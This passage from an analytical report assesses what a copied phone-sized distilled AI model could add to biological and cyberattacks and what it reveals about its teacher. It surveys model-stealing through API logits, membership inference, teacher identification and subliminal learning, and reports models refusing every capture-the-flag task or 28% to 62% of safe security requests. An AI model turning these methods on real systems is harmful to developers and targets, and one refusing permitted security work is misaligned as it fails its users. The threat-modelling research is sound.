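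Those who rely on the trial can answer that, even at the top of the range for the core tasks, only about 15% of novices would have finished, and they had equipment and materials that a real attacker would need to acquire. One of the trial's authors reports in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that the result surprised most experts and forecasters and led several to lower their estimates of current risk. It seems fair to read the first premise as "modest help" rather than "no help". That weakens the conclusion to the same degree, but if frontier models help only modestly, a weaker student is unlikely to help a lot.

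The trial ended in August 2025, and frontier models have improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and mention newer systems designed for biology that make fewer errors with genetic sequences. People have also had more practice using AI. If a similar trial found that today's frontier models help novices substantially, the argument would no longer set a low limit on what models distilled from them can do.

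One reply is that a student doesn't inherit all of its teacher's progress. Distillation transfers reasoning fairly well but not rare facts, and the DNA task in the trial went wrong partly because of specific details. A new student therefore probably helps less than its teacher, but this evidence doesn't show how much less. The argument therefore needs periodic new trials, and the METR post proposes two a year. Including a phone-sized model in a trial would be better still, because it would test the conclusion directly. The post estimates that the first trial cost $1.9 million and describes adding another model to such a trial as straightforward.

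**Skilled users.** Everyone in the trial was a novice, and according to the METR post, the trial directly tested only whether AI lets novices do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. A trained biologist can ask more precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. Someone with good laboratory technique who lacks knowledge of a particular field may be the most worrying case, because they already have the manual skill the novices lacked, and the computer-based study suggests that AI is good at supplying knowledge.

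This objection is valid against the trial, which provides almost no evidence about skilled users, but it is weaker against the conclusion about phone models. Skilled users can read the scientific literature themselves, and a specialist would learn little from a small model that troubleshoots no better than a specialist does. The model might still help a biologist from a neighbouring field, but the large open-weight models would help more. How much AI adds to a skilled team's work is an important question for frontier models, but a student model extracted from a phone is unlikely to add much that larger models don't.

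A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, block them and close accounts. Nobody monitors a copied model, so its user can ask anything as often as they like. Someone who would never risk asking a commercial chatbot suspicious questions might ask a copy. On this view, comparing the student with frontier models is a mistake, because the frontier models an attacker can reach are monitored.

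The trial partly addresses this, since its participants used frontier models without safety classifiers and still finished no more often. Running a model unmonitored doesn't add to its knowledge, though it does make the weights more useful to someone who fears detection. Every open-weight model offers the same privacy.

A small model doesn't need to store facts that its user can supply in documents. Meta tested this with questions that can usually be answered only from one particular scientific paper. The models did much better once they could search a library of papers, and the 32-billion-parameter CWM then performed about as well as the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder. If a phone model has the right documents, it may matter very little that it stores less knowledge than its teacher.

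Meta's library contained every paper the questions were about, whereas an attacker would first have to work out which papers to look for. Retrieval also helped less with other kinds of work. Meta gave the models software for handling genetic sequences, but they still did worse than human experts on questions about those sequences. In the trial, both groups had the web, and the AI group also had frontier models to help them make sense of what they found, yet about 19 in 20 people in the AI group didn't finish.

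The hazardous knowledge would come from the documents, which would work equally well with a free model. The student would contribute only its ability to read and reason, which is the part of a teacher's capability that small models are acquiring fastest. As small models improve at this, a low score on a test of stored biological facts will become weaker evidence that a small model is harmless, whether someone extracted it from a phone or downloaded it.

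## Cyber skill in small models

A small student may keep more of its teacher's skill at breaking into computers than at laboratory biology, which depends more on rare facts. Most of what an intruder needs to know is about widely used software, which many texts describe. The rest is a routine of exploring the system, guessing at a weakness, testing the guess and reading the result. The result usually comes back in seconds, whereas a novice in the laboratory trial could work for days from a wrong DNA sequence. A small model also takes little compute to run, so its user can retry many times.

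A real operation, however, is long. An intruder has to keep track of many machines and passwords, abandon dead ends and return to things noticed hours earlier. Small models fall furthest behind on long tasks, as Gemma 4's command-line scores showed. It therefore matters a great deal whether a test requires a model to answer security questions, find a flaw in code that someone has already singled out, or complete an attack unaided.

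### Answering questions

Small models do best at answering questions about security. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes CyberPal 2.0, a family of models with 4 to 20 billion parameters and extra training on security material. At matching a software flaw to its standard category, the 20B model beat every other model compared, including Google's Sec-Gemini v1, and the three smaller CyberPal models shared second place. On multiple-choice questions, the 20B model came second to Sec-Gemini and ahead of OpenAI's o1, while the 4B model came close to o3-mini. Sec-Gemini, o1 and o3-mini were strong models in early 2025. But exploiting a flaw is much harder than naming its category, and these scores have the same weakness as WMDP's.

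### Finding a flaw in code already singled out

*VulnLLM-R* (2025) presents a 7-billion-parameter model trained on filtered and corrected reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The model outperformed both teachers, as well as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at judging whether a piece of code was vulnerable.

The best-known claim of this kind came in April 2026, just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its skill at finding and exploiting unknown flaws. Within two days, the security firm AISLE published a reply, Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort took two flaws that Anthropic had showcased, extracted the relevant code and gave it to eight cheaper models, most of them open-weight. All eight recognised the first flaw, a 17-year-old error in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has 20 billion parameters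 and uses 3.6 billion at a time, much like Apple's Core Advanced. The second flaw, in OpenBSD, was subtler. Only gpt-oss-120b explained it fully, and gpt-oss-20b missed it.

Fort, who founded AISLE, concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

The main objection was that AISLE had already done the hard part by picking out the relevant code for the small models. Mythos had received a whole program and a general instruction to find a vulnerability. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the small models' task to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. *Are Mythos Cyber Capabilities Overstated? Yes and No*, a penetration tester's essay on LessWrong, points out that the OpenBSD prompt also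 hinted at the kind of arithmetic involved. Fort had acknowledged that the small models' results were an upper bound on what they would achieve in an unguided scan.

Another reader noticed that gpt-oss-20b also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, and Fort confirmed that it did so in three runs out of three. Its correct answer on the original code was therefore poor evidence that it could tell vulnerable code from safe code. Larger models also report flaws in safe code. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that four of six frontier models caught at least 95% of the flaws in C code, but that at most 58% of their alarms were correct.

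Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five large models the whole file without hints, eight times each. GPT-5.4 ranked the right FreeBSD function first in two of its eight runs, and the other four models never did. When Semgrep supplied only that function, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the flaw every time. Singling out the code evidently made the flaw much easier to find.

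AISLE then built a simple scanner to single out the relevant code. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes how a cheap model writes a briefing on each file, searches the file for common kinds of flaw and reviews its own findings several times. With this help, gpt-oss-20b found the FreeBSD flaw in the full 1,653-line file in two of three runs, and it raised no false alarm about that flaw in the repaired version. This answers much of the objection for the FreeBSD flaw, the easier of the two, but Fort doesn't report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way.

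AISLE also ran the scanner on about 35,000 FreeBSD files, using GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model. Hundreds of findings passed the model's own review. Staff examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants, and some were real, previously unreported bugs. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) credits AISLE with six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in Curl, a widely used program for transferring data. AISLE's commercial system, which produced that record, uses a range of models, so the record is little evidence of what small models can do on their own.

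AISLE has published the scanner, so anyone can already run it with gpt-oss-20b.

### Completing an attack

Researchers often measure cyber skill with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a deliberately flawed program or system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Cybench is a set of 40 such tasks from professional competitions. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen models on Cybench before and after training them on 9,464 simulated attempts that a larger DeepSeek model had generated. *CT0* (2026) reports results on Cybench's subtasks, which divide each task into smaller steps. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested a frontier model, GPT-5.5, on 39 of the tasks.

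*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) covers one stage of an attack, in which a model starts with an ordinary account on a Linux computer and has to gain full control of the machine. The student model first learned from successful attempts by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large open-weight model, and then from its own trial and error, with a program checking each attempt.

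| Test | Small model | As released | After security training | Larger model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, whole tasks | Qwen3 8B | 5.0% | 10.0% | GPT-5.5: 94.1% | Zhuo and colleagues; Kassianik and colleagues |
| Cybench, whole tasks | Qwen3 14B | 12.5% | 20.0% | GPT-5.5: 94.1% | Zhuo and colleagues; Kassianik and colleagues |
| Cybench, subtasks | Qwen3.5 4B | 7.6% | 21.1% | 800B security model: 56.1% | *CT0* |
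| Gaining control of a Linux computer | Qwen3 4B | 40.8% | 93.3% | Claude Opus 4.7: 100% | Normann and colleagues |

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is rough because GPT-5.5 had different tools and up to three chances to submit an answer, but those differences can't explain a gap this wide. Scores for some newer commercial models aren't useful here. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored zero on Cybench because it refused every attempt. Scores on public tasks may also overstate every model's skill. In *CTFusion* (2026), GPT-4.1 solved 16.9% of the tasks in a public benchmark and 7.1% of those in live competitions.

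Phi-3.5-mini, from which Microsoft derived Phi Silica, did badly on *DefenderBench* (2025). It won 8.3% of simulated network intrusions and generally failed to take over any further machines.

The Linux result is the exception. The task is short and well documented, and success is easy to check. Ten of the 12 test scenarios used types of weakness that the student had practised on other machines, and it succeeded in every run of those ten. The skill hardly carried over to the one type that the researchers had deliberately withheld. The student succeeded in 2 of 10 runs on that type, while Gemma 4 31B succeeded in all 10 without special training. The training cost about $121, and an attacker could do it as easily with Qwen3 4B as with a copied phone model.

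Whole operations are much harder for models than short tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. Completing one of these requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two very large open-weight models. The better one, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks. On the 32-step network, it only matched one released almost seven months earlier, and it stalled after about 11 steps even with up to 100 million tokens per run. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's networks.

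AISI can't tell whether the open models stalled because they lacked security skill or because they lacked persistence. It also treats its test networks as weaker evidence than its larger set of short tasks. Still, if models of that size stall, a phone-sized model is very unlikely to finish. Real networks can be even harder, since AISI's have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

### A hundred attempts at 2%

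Cheap repetition could make up for some of this weakness. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts (p = 0.02), its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (k = 100) is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

Repetition helps even more if the model can check and repeat each step. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. With one attempt at each step, its chance of completing the attack is 0.8^32, or 0.08%. With up to three attempts at each step, its success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.2^3 = 99.2%, and its chance of completing the attack rises to 77%. This is probably the best reason to think a small model could do more damage in cyberattacks than its single-attempt scores suggest.

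Both calculations are wrong if the model keeps failing for the same reason. Suppose the 2% is an average over 100 targets, and the model always defeats two of them and never defeats the rest. A hundred attempts at a randomly chosen target then have a 2% chance of producing a success, the same as one attempt. The Linux results show a milder form of this. If the student had an independent 93.3% chance of success on each attempt, it would succeed at least once in two attempts 99.6% of the time. But all of its failures were in one scenario, where it succeeds 20% of the time, so a second attempt raises the average only to 94.7%. Meta gave four open-weight models, all larger than a phone model, ten attempts at each Cybench task, and none solved more than about 28% of the tasks.

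There is little data on how independent repeated attempts usually are. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) notes that earlier studies typically reported only one to ten runs per model. On a real network, a failed attempt can alert the defenders or lock an account, which makes the next attempt harder.

Repeated attempts also help only if the user can reliably recognise success. Otherwise, a hundred attempts with a 2% success rate yield, on average, two right answers mixed in with 98 wrong ones. The problem is worse when flaws are rare. If a model checks 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and catches nine of the ten but also flags 10% of the sound ones, its user gets about 1,000 alarms, of which nine are real. Running the code can show which ones are real, but someone has to write an input that triggers the flaw, which takes more skill than pointing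 to it.

Large models can also be cheap to use. Normann and colleagues put the cost of each success at about $0.002 for their student and $0.18 for Claude Opus 4.7. The student's teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost only $0.005 per success and succeeded 99.2% of the time. The teacher's weights take up about 160 GB, so a small model mainly helps an attacker who is limited to a home computer and doesn't want to send requests to an outside service.

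### Grading how much an answer helps an attacker

The same security answer can help a defender repair a flaw and an attacker exploit it. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, grade how far each answer would take an attacker. They divide each of 430 tasks into three requests: explain a flaw in some code, demonstrate that a known flaw is real (a "proof of concept"), and turn it into a working attack. They count explanations as safe and working attacks as risky. Demonstrations fall in between, so three security experts scored each one by how much work a correct answer would leave for the attacker:

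| Score | What a correct answer provides |
|---|---|
| 1 | evidence that the flaw can be triggered |
| 2 | a limited effect that the attacker controls |
| 3 | a strong, reusable capability that falls short of the attacker's goal |
| 4 | the unauthorised result itself, or nearly so |

In their main analysis, Saebo and colleagues treat scores of 3 and 4 as risky. Pairs of experts gave the same score 52.5% of the time, but their scores fell on the same side of that cutoff 82.4% of the time. The scores also predicted differences in effort. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash built 26 of 27 attacks when it received a working demonstration with a score of 4, compared with 15 without it.

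Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. Of the closed models' refusals, 99.5% came from the provider's filters or from an automatic switch to another model, and 0.5% came from the model itself. The models themselves might have refused more often without the filters. Even so, the result suggests that much of the protection lies outside the weights, so a thief who copied the weights would get a model without that protection.

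The three open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested, none of them phone-sized, rarely refused and completed 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results could be checked. A copied student's marginal exposure on these tasks is what it adds beyond that baseline.

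## What a copied student reveals about its teacher

Free open-weight models can substitute for a copied student's capability, but they don't provide the information it reveals about its teacher. Someone who holds a copied student has its weights and accompanying files, and can compute the probability it assigns to any text. Most of this is evidence about the student, and only some is also evidence about the teacher.

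### The student's own design

The files show exactly how the developer built the student, including the number and width of its layers, its vocabulary and any adapters. A copy of Core Advanced would also reveal details that Apple left out of its announcement, such as the number of experts. Those details would expose Apple's work rather than Google's, because Apple built the design on instruction-following pruning, a technique from its own researchers. A teacher can also supply text or soft labels to a student of a different design, so the layout of Core Advanced doesn't reveal the layout of Gemini.

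The vocabulary is a better clue, but Simon identified Core Advanced's vocabulary without opening a model file, so a thief would learn nothing new from the vocabulary.

Adapters can show what a later stage of training changed, because the base model underneath them stays fixed. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes how to identify traits a student picked up from its teacher, using only the adapter and the base model. On a phone, that would work only if the company had trained the adapter on the teacher's outputs. Apple instead used the adapters on its 2025 model to recover quality lost in compression.

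### Which model was the teacher

A student's text alone is weak evidence of which model taught it. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2 on the outputs of five larger open-weight models, one teacher per copy, and then tried to match students to teachers. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Similar wording did not reliably identify the teacher, and neither did the probability that each teacher assigned to the student's text. Sentence structure worked better. They trained a simple classifier on the most common sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb. It identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task.

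Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got far better results by bringing in an earlier version of the student. They collect text from each candidate teacher and compute

score = earlier version's loss on the text − student's loss on the text

The candidate with the highest score is the likely teacher. Suppose the student's average loss per token is 0.9 on candidate A's text and 0.6 on candidate B's, and the earlier version's losses were 1.3 and 0.7. The student has improved by 0.4 on A's text and only 0.1 on B's, which suggests that A is the teacher. The student's lower loss on B's text may simply mean that B's text is easier to predict.

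Rawat and colleagues tried to identify the teachers of 19 phone-sized students, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters each, from four candidates. Their method picked the right teacher every time. Using only the student's loss, they identified the right teacher for 29% of one teacher's students and for none of the other two teachers' students. In one set of tests, 32 training examples were enough to distinguish the right teacher. They also tested seven public models that developers had trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the method picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for all seven.

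The method needs the probabilities that the student assigns to text it didn't write, which anyone with a copy of its weights can compute. Other requirements are harder to meet. Accuracy fell to zero when Rawat and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1's final answers without its reasoning traces. Many closed models show customers only answers or summaries of their reasoning. The tests also covered only students that had learned from one teacher, in the last stage of training.

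Deciding whether the teacher is among the candidates is also harder than picking the best match from a list that includes it. The decision requires a threshold, and the right threshold varies from teacher to teacher. For each teacher, Rawat and colleagues set the threshold without using that teacher's students, then removed the teacher from the list. For 5 of the 19 students, the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher.

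Among phone models, Gemini Nano 4 is the best suited to this test because Google has published its base, Gemma 4. Comparing the two could show whether Google trained Nano 4 further on Gemini's outputs. Apple's models are harder to test this way. Apple refined both Core Advanced and the smaller AFM 3 Core on Gemini's outputs, so much of the signal would cancel out in a comparison between them. Using Apple's 2025 model as the reference is also a problem, because it has a different vocabulary and may have a different origin.

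Some teachers leave more specific traces in their students. OpenAI's o1 used unusual Unicode characters so often that Rawat and colleagues could detect the pattern in all four students they trained on its text, though they regard this as a cue, not proof. Li compares the wrong answers two models give about rare facts. Models that share weights make the same mistakes more often than models trained separately, so this test might show whether Apple's models began as Google's weights. The test only requires asking the models questions, which a phone's owner may be able to do without copying anything.

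Identifying the teacher may not expose it much. An Apple executive has already named Gemini as a teacher, and Microsoft has documented where Mu came from. If a student's origin is undisclosed, as with Samsung's Gauss 2 Compact, identifying the teacher could embarrass the student's developer or show that it broke another company's terms of service, and the teacher's developer might welcome the discovery.

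### Whether a document was in the teacher's training data

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a developer trained a model on a particular example. A publisher might use one to find out whether a teacher had learned from its books. If the publisher can't access the teacher, it could run the attack on the student instead.

Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, showed that small student models can reveal whether a given example was in their teacher's training data. They trained many teachers, some with the example and some without it, distilled a student from each, and recorded how the two groups of students differed. If a new student resembles those whose teachers saw the example, its own teacher probably saw it too. In one case, a student's predictions on ten other images revealed with 73% accuracy whether its teacher had trained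 on a picture of a red parrot. Eight of the ten images weren't of birds, but most had similar red colours, which the teacher had learned from the parrot picture to associate slightly with birds.

An attack through the student can't be stronger than the best possible attack on the teacher, because all the student's information about the teacher's data came through the teacher. This limit doesn't apply if the developer also trained the student on the same documents. That may be why *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which compared 12 teacher–student pairs, found that training examples were less well protected in students than in teachers.

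Jagielski and colleagues needed about 100 extra models to calibrate each attack, which nobody could afford with a frontier teacher. Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, tried cheaper attacks on language models. They fine-tuned teachers of up to 7 billion parameters on 5,500 private examples and distilled students using 5,500 different ones. They measured success by AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random example from the teacher's training data higher than a random example from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. The best attacks on the teachers reached 0.93 to 0.98. Attacking through the students lowered this to between 0.64 and 0.83, depending on the distillation method. Students leaked less when they were smaller or distilled with reverse KL.

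Those figures probably overstate the risk from a phone model. The attack that reached 0.83 compared the student with a version of the teacher from before it was trained on the private examples, which a phone's owner does not have. A teacher fine-tuned on a few thousand examples is also much easier to attack than one trained on trillions of tokens.

Students rarely reproduce their teacher's training text word for word. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.4-billion-parameter student on the same million passages. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. The teacher memorised 1,955 passages that a model of the student's size didn't memorise when trained alone. The student, which learned from the teacher's soft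 labels, memorised only 18 of these, although it had seen them all. Training a student on text the teacher had written, instead of on soft labels, passed on 2.7 times as many.

Zhang and colleagues report a higher figure, with students reproducing 11% of what their teachers had memorised. But they count every passage that both models memorised, while Borkar and colleagues leave out those that a small model would memorise anyway, which made up nearly all of the overlap in their experiment.

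A further difficulty is that a phone model's developer also trained it on other text. If a copy of AFM 3 Core can reproduce a paragraph from a novel, the paragraph could have come from Gemini, but it more likely came from Apple's own data. Tang and Yang found that a common form of distillation passes on few facts, so a gap in the student's knowledge doesn't show that the teacher has the same gap.

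### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student can also pick up habits from its teacher that nobody can see in the training text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. The standard experiment, as Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, goes as follows:

1. Researchers take an ordinary model and instruct it to love owls. This is the teacher.
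2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362, 144, 711.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. They train a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls. This is the student.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often outputs "owl". *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a version with cats, in which a 7-billion-parameter model chose the cat 3.1% of the time before training and 91.1% of the time after training on numbers from a teacher instructed to love cats. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without that instruction, chose the cat 2.9% of the time.

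Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Here is a simplified version. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. A training step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs moves the student's weights by

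step = η Jᵀ J d

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The part of the step that points towards the teacher is proportional to

d · step = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

This can't be negative for any input. Training on numbers therefore tends to pull the student towards the teacher as a whole, including the part of d that concerns owls. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because a small change to one then has no fixed relation to a small change to the other.

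Several experiments support this. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences for cats, dogs and tigers didn't pass between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the finding to a skill. A model became better at counting letters after training on general answers from a copy of itself that had practised letter counting. A student from another model family scored 9.5% after the same kind of training, compared with 9.3% for its control.

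Tang and colleagues found that a student can pick up its teacher's preference without sharing its weights, though sharing them helps a great deal. They tested small models on numbers that a teacher had written, and counted how many students preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
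|---|---|---|
| Same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

The large drop comes after the first row, where teacher and student start from the same finished model. Sharing only the random weights that pretraining started from helps much less, and in a second model family it didn't help at all.

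Soft labels, by contrast, can pass a preference between different models. When the students wrote the text and the teachers supplied probabilities, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In smaller tests, students that shared their teacher's model had no consistent advantage. This transfer is easier to explain, because the teacher gives "bear" a higher probability in many contexts and the student learns to do the same. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss in one version of the method, transfer dropped sharply, and almost none remained between two models of different sizes.

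Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to low-rank adapters, which allow training to change each weight matrix in only a few directions. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually faded when the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives, differed between training and testing. Feng and colleagues dispute the first finding. With 25,800 training examples, a student named the cat 3% of the time when all its weights were trained and 87% of the time with the most restrictive adapter, but this gap narrowed with more data. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. A company that trains on far more text than these experiments used can't assume that training all the weights prevents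 the effect.

### Apple's "common initial foundation"

Apple's remark that its five AFM 3 models "shared a common initial foundation" does not show that they meet the condition for subliminal learning, which concerns what a student shares with its teacher. The remark describes what the five models share with each other.

A 3-billion-parameter model can't start from the same weights as a frontier model, because their weight matrices have different dimensions. A developer can get close by cutting a large model down or enlarging a small one. Apple enlarged a small one in 2025, building the teacher from copies of the student's blocks. That pair comes closer to sharing starting weights than any other documented phone model and its teacher. But the student exposes very little, because the teacher was a mid-sized Apple model, and the only purpose Apple describes for it was to train the student.

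The 2026 models could be closely related to Apple's own server models. If Apple reshaped a single trained model into five, the phone model, AFM 3 Core, may share behaviors with AFM 3 Cloud Pro, Apple's most capable server model, whether or not one was distilled from the other. A copy of the phone model could then be better evidence about Apple's server models than about Gemini. A close relative of a proprietary model can also help someone study that model's weaknesses.

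If Google supplied soft labels, traits could have passed from Gemini without any shared weights, but someone would still have to find them. The researchers in the experiments knew which trait to look for because they had chosen it, and they measured it against a control student. Someone with a copy of the phone model has no list of Gemini's hidden traits and no version of AFM 3 Core trained without Gemini to compare it with. A strange preference in the copy could come from Gemini, from Apple's data or from chance.

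### Why the teacher's weights and size stay hidden

Defenders of shipping distilled models can point out that the student doesn't contain the teacher's weights and, if the teacher is a frontier model, is far too small to hold them. Even a perfect copy of the teacher's behaviour wouldn't be enough to work out its exact weights, because many different sets of weights produce identical outputs.

A student doesn't reveal its teacher's size because, according to Busbridge and colleagues' formula, teachers of different sizes can produce equally good students. Li's test of rare facts wouldn't help estimate that size, because it would mostly measure the student's own capacity.

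This argument is strong for weights and size but weaker for habits of style and reasoning. Students copy these habits readily, which made it possible to trace so many students to DeepSeek-R1.

### What APIs have leaked

Teachers have given away more about their design through their own APIs. A model's last step is to multiply an internal list of h numbers by a fixed matrix W, which produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary:

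logits = W × internal list

The hidden size h is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens or more. Every set of logits is a mixture of the same h columns of W, so once someone has collected the logits for h prompts, each new set is a combination of earlier ones. By seeing when this starts to happen, they can learn h. They can also use the collected logits to recover W, up to a transformation that doesn't affect the outputs.

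Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted parts of commercial models through their APIs. The APIs at the time showed only the few highest token probabilities, but they let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, which was enough to reconstruct the rest. For under $20, they recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage. For under $200, they found the hidden size of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, and they estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. Separately, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden size at about 4,096.

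OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most providers now reveal only the probability of the token the model chose, and no longer let customers adjust logits. Ellis and colleagues could still estimate a model's size from those single probabilities and the time the model takes to start answering. Across 32 open models, their estimates of hidden size were off by 23% on average. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, their estimates of the number of layers and of parameters were off by about 53%. The method needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters, which would cost more than $200,000 at $1 per million tokens.

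A model's text alone can give a rough idea of its size. Li's estimates, based on recall of rare facts, are usually within a factor of three of the true parameter count. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) derives a minimum size from how accurately a model continues famous texts, such as classic novels and religious works.

Any paying customer can therefore learn more about a teacher's size than a thief can learn from its student. The customer can also learn more about how the teacher answers, because they can query it directly while the thief has only an imprecise copy. A student is most informative when customers can't buy access to its teacher. That may be the case for Apple's phone models, if their teacher was a version of Gemini that Google doesn't sell. The phone models might then be some of the only evidence about that version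 available outside the two companies.

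## Whether a copied student helps someone distil a frontier API

Someone who wants a frontier model's abilities, and not just facts about it, can query its API and train a student on the answers. A copied phone model already answers somewhat like its teacher, so starting from the copy might save work. The argument that this endangers the teacher has three premises:

1. A copied student is a better starting point than any open-weight model.
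2. A better starting point means fewer or cheaper queries to reach a given level.
3. The starting point is what limits the attacker, rather than access to the API, the risk of detection or computing power.

The first premise is false for several phone models and doubtful for the others. The second is mostly right. The third fits poorly with the distillation campaigns that AI companies described in 2026.

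### Phone models against free ones

Phi-4-mini is an open-weight model, and Gemini Nano 4 and Phi Silica derive from open-weight models. A thief who copied any of the three would have nearly the same starting point as someone who downloaded the corresponding open-weight model for free.

Apple's models have no published base, so the first premise is more likely to hold for them. The free models nearest in size to AFM 3 Core include Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen3 4B, and those nearest to Core Advanced include gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 26B. Apple's models may be better at the tasks Apple built them for, but Core Advanced did poorly on Simon's small mathematics test, and outsiders have little other evidence.

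An attacker can also start from a free model too large to fit on a phone, and Google DeepMind's scores for Gemma 4 give an idea of how much more capable such a model is. Tau2 tests whether a model can use software tools while helping a simulated customer, and MRCR tests whether it can find the right passages in a very long conversation.

| Test | 31B | 26B, 3.8B active | 12B | E4B | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
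| Tau2 | 76.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% | 42.2% | 24.5% |
| BigBench Extra Hard (varied reasoning problems) | 74.4% | 64.8% | 53.0% | 33.1% | 21.9% |
| MRCR | 66.4% | 44.1% | 43.4% | 25.4% | 19.1% |

The 12B model scores almost three times as high as E2B on tool use. With 4-bit weights it takes up about 6 GB, so it fits on an ordinary laptop. Someone with a server can start from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has over 500 times as many parameters as AFM 3 Core. A copied phone model would have to make up for these gaps in tool use and size to be the better starting point.

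The copied model is also awkward to train. Google DeepMind publishes each Gemma 4 model both before and after it is trained as an assistant, in a format that standard software can load. A phone holds only the finished assistant, often in the developer's own format and with only a few bits per weight. Training makes many tiny adjustments to the weights, and a weight with only four possible values can't record them. The thief would have to convert the weights to higher precision first, or train an adapter on top of them, and neither restores what the compression lost.

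### What kinship with the teacher is worth

The copy might still have an advantage that benchmarks don't measure, because it learned from the model the attacker wants to distil. It could share the teacher's tokenizer, style or even initial weights.

A shared tokenizer is useful mainly for training on soft labels, which commercial APIs rarely supply in full. It is also easy to get, since Core Advanced has the same vocabulary size as Gemma 3, which anyone can download.

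Copying a student's style gives an attacker little advantage because style can be learned from so few examples. In one of Rawat and colleagues' tests, 32 training examples were enough to leave a recognisable trace of the teacher. Starting with a copy that already sounds like Gemini saves the attacker perhaps a few hundred queries.

Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that shared initial weights would help more, but a phone model can't share them with a frontier model. A copy of AFM 3 Core might help someone imitate Apple's server models, which share its initial foundation, but we can infer little from this about whether it would help them imitate Gemini.

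### What an API withholds

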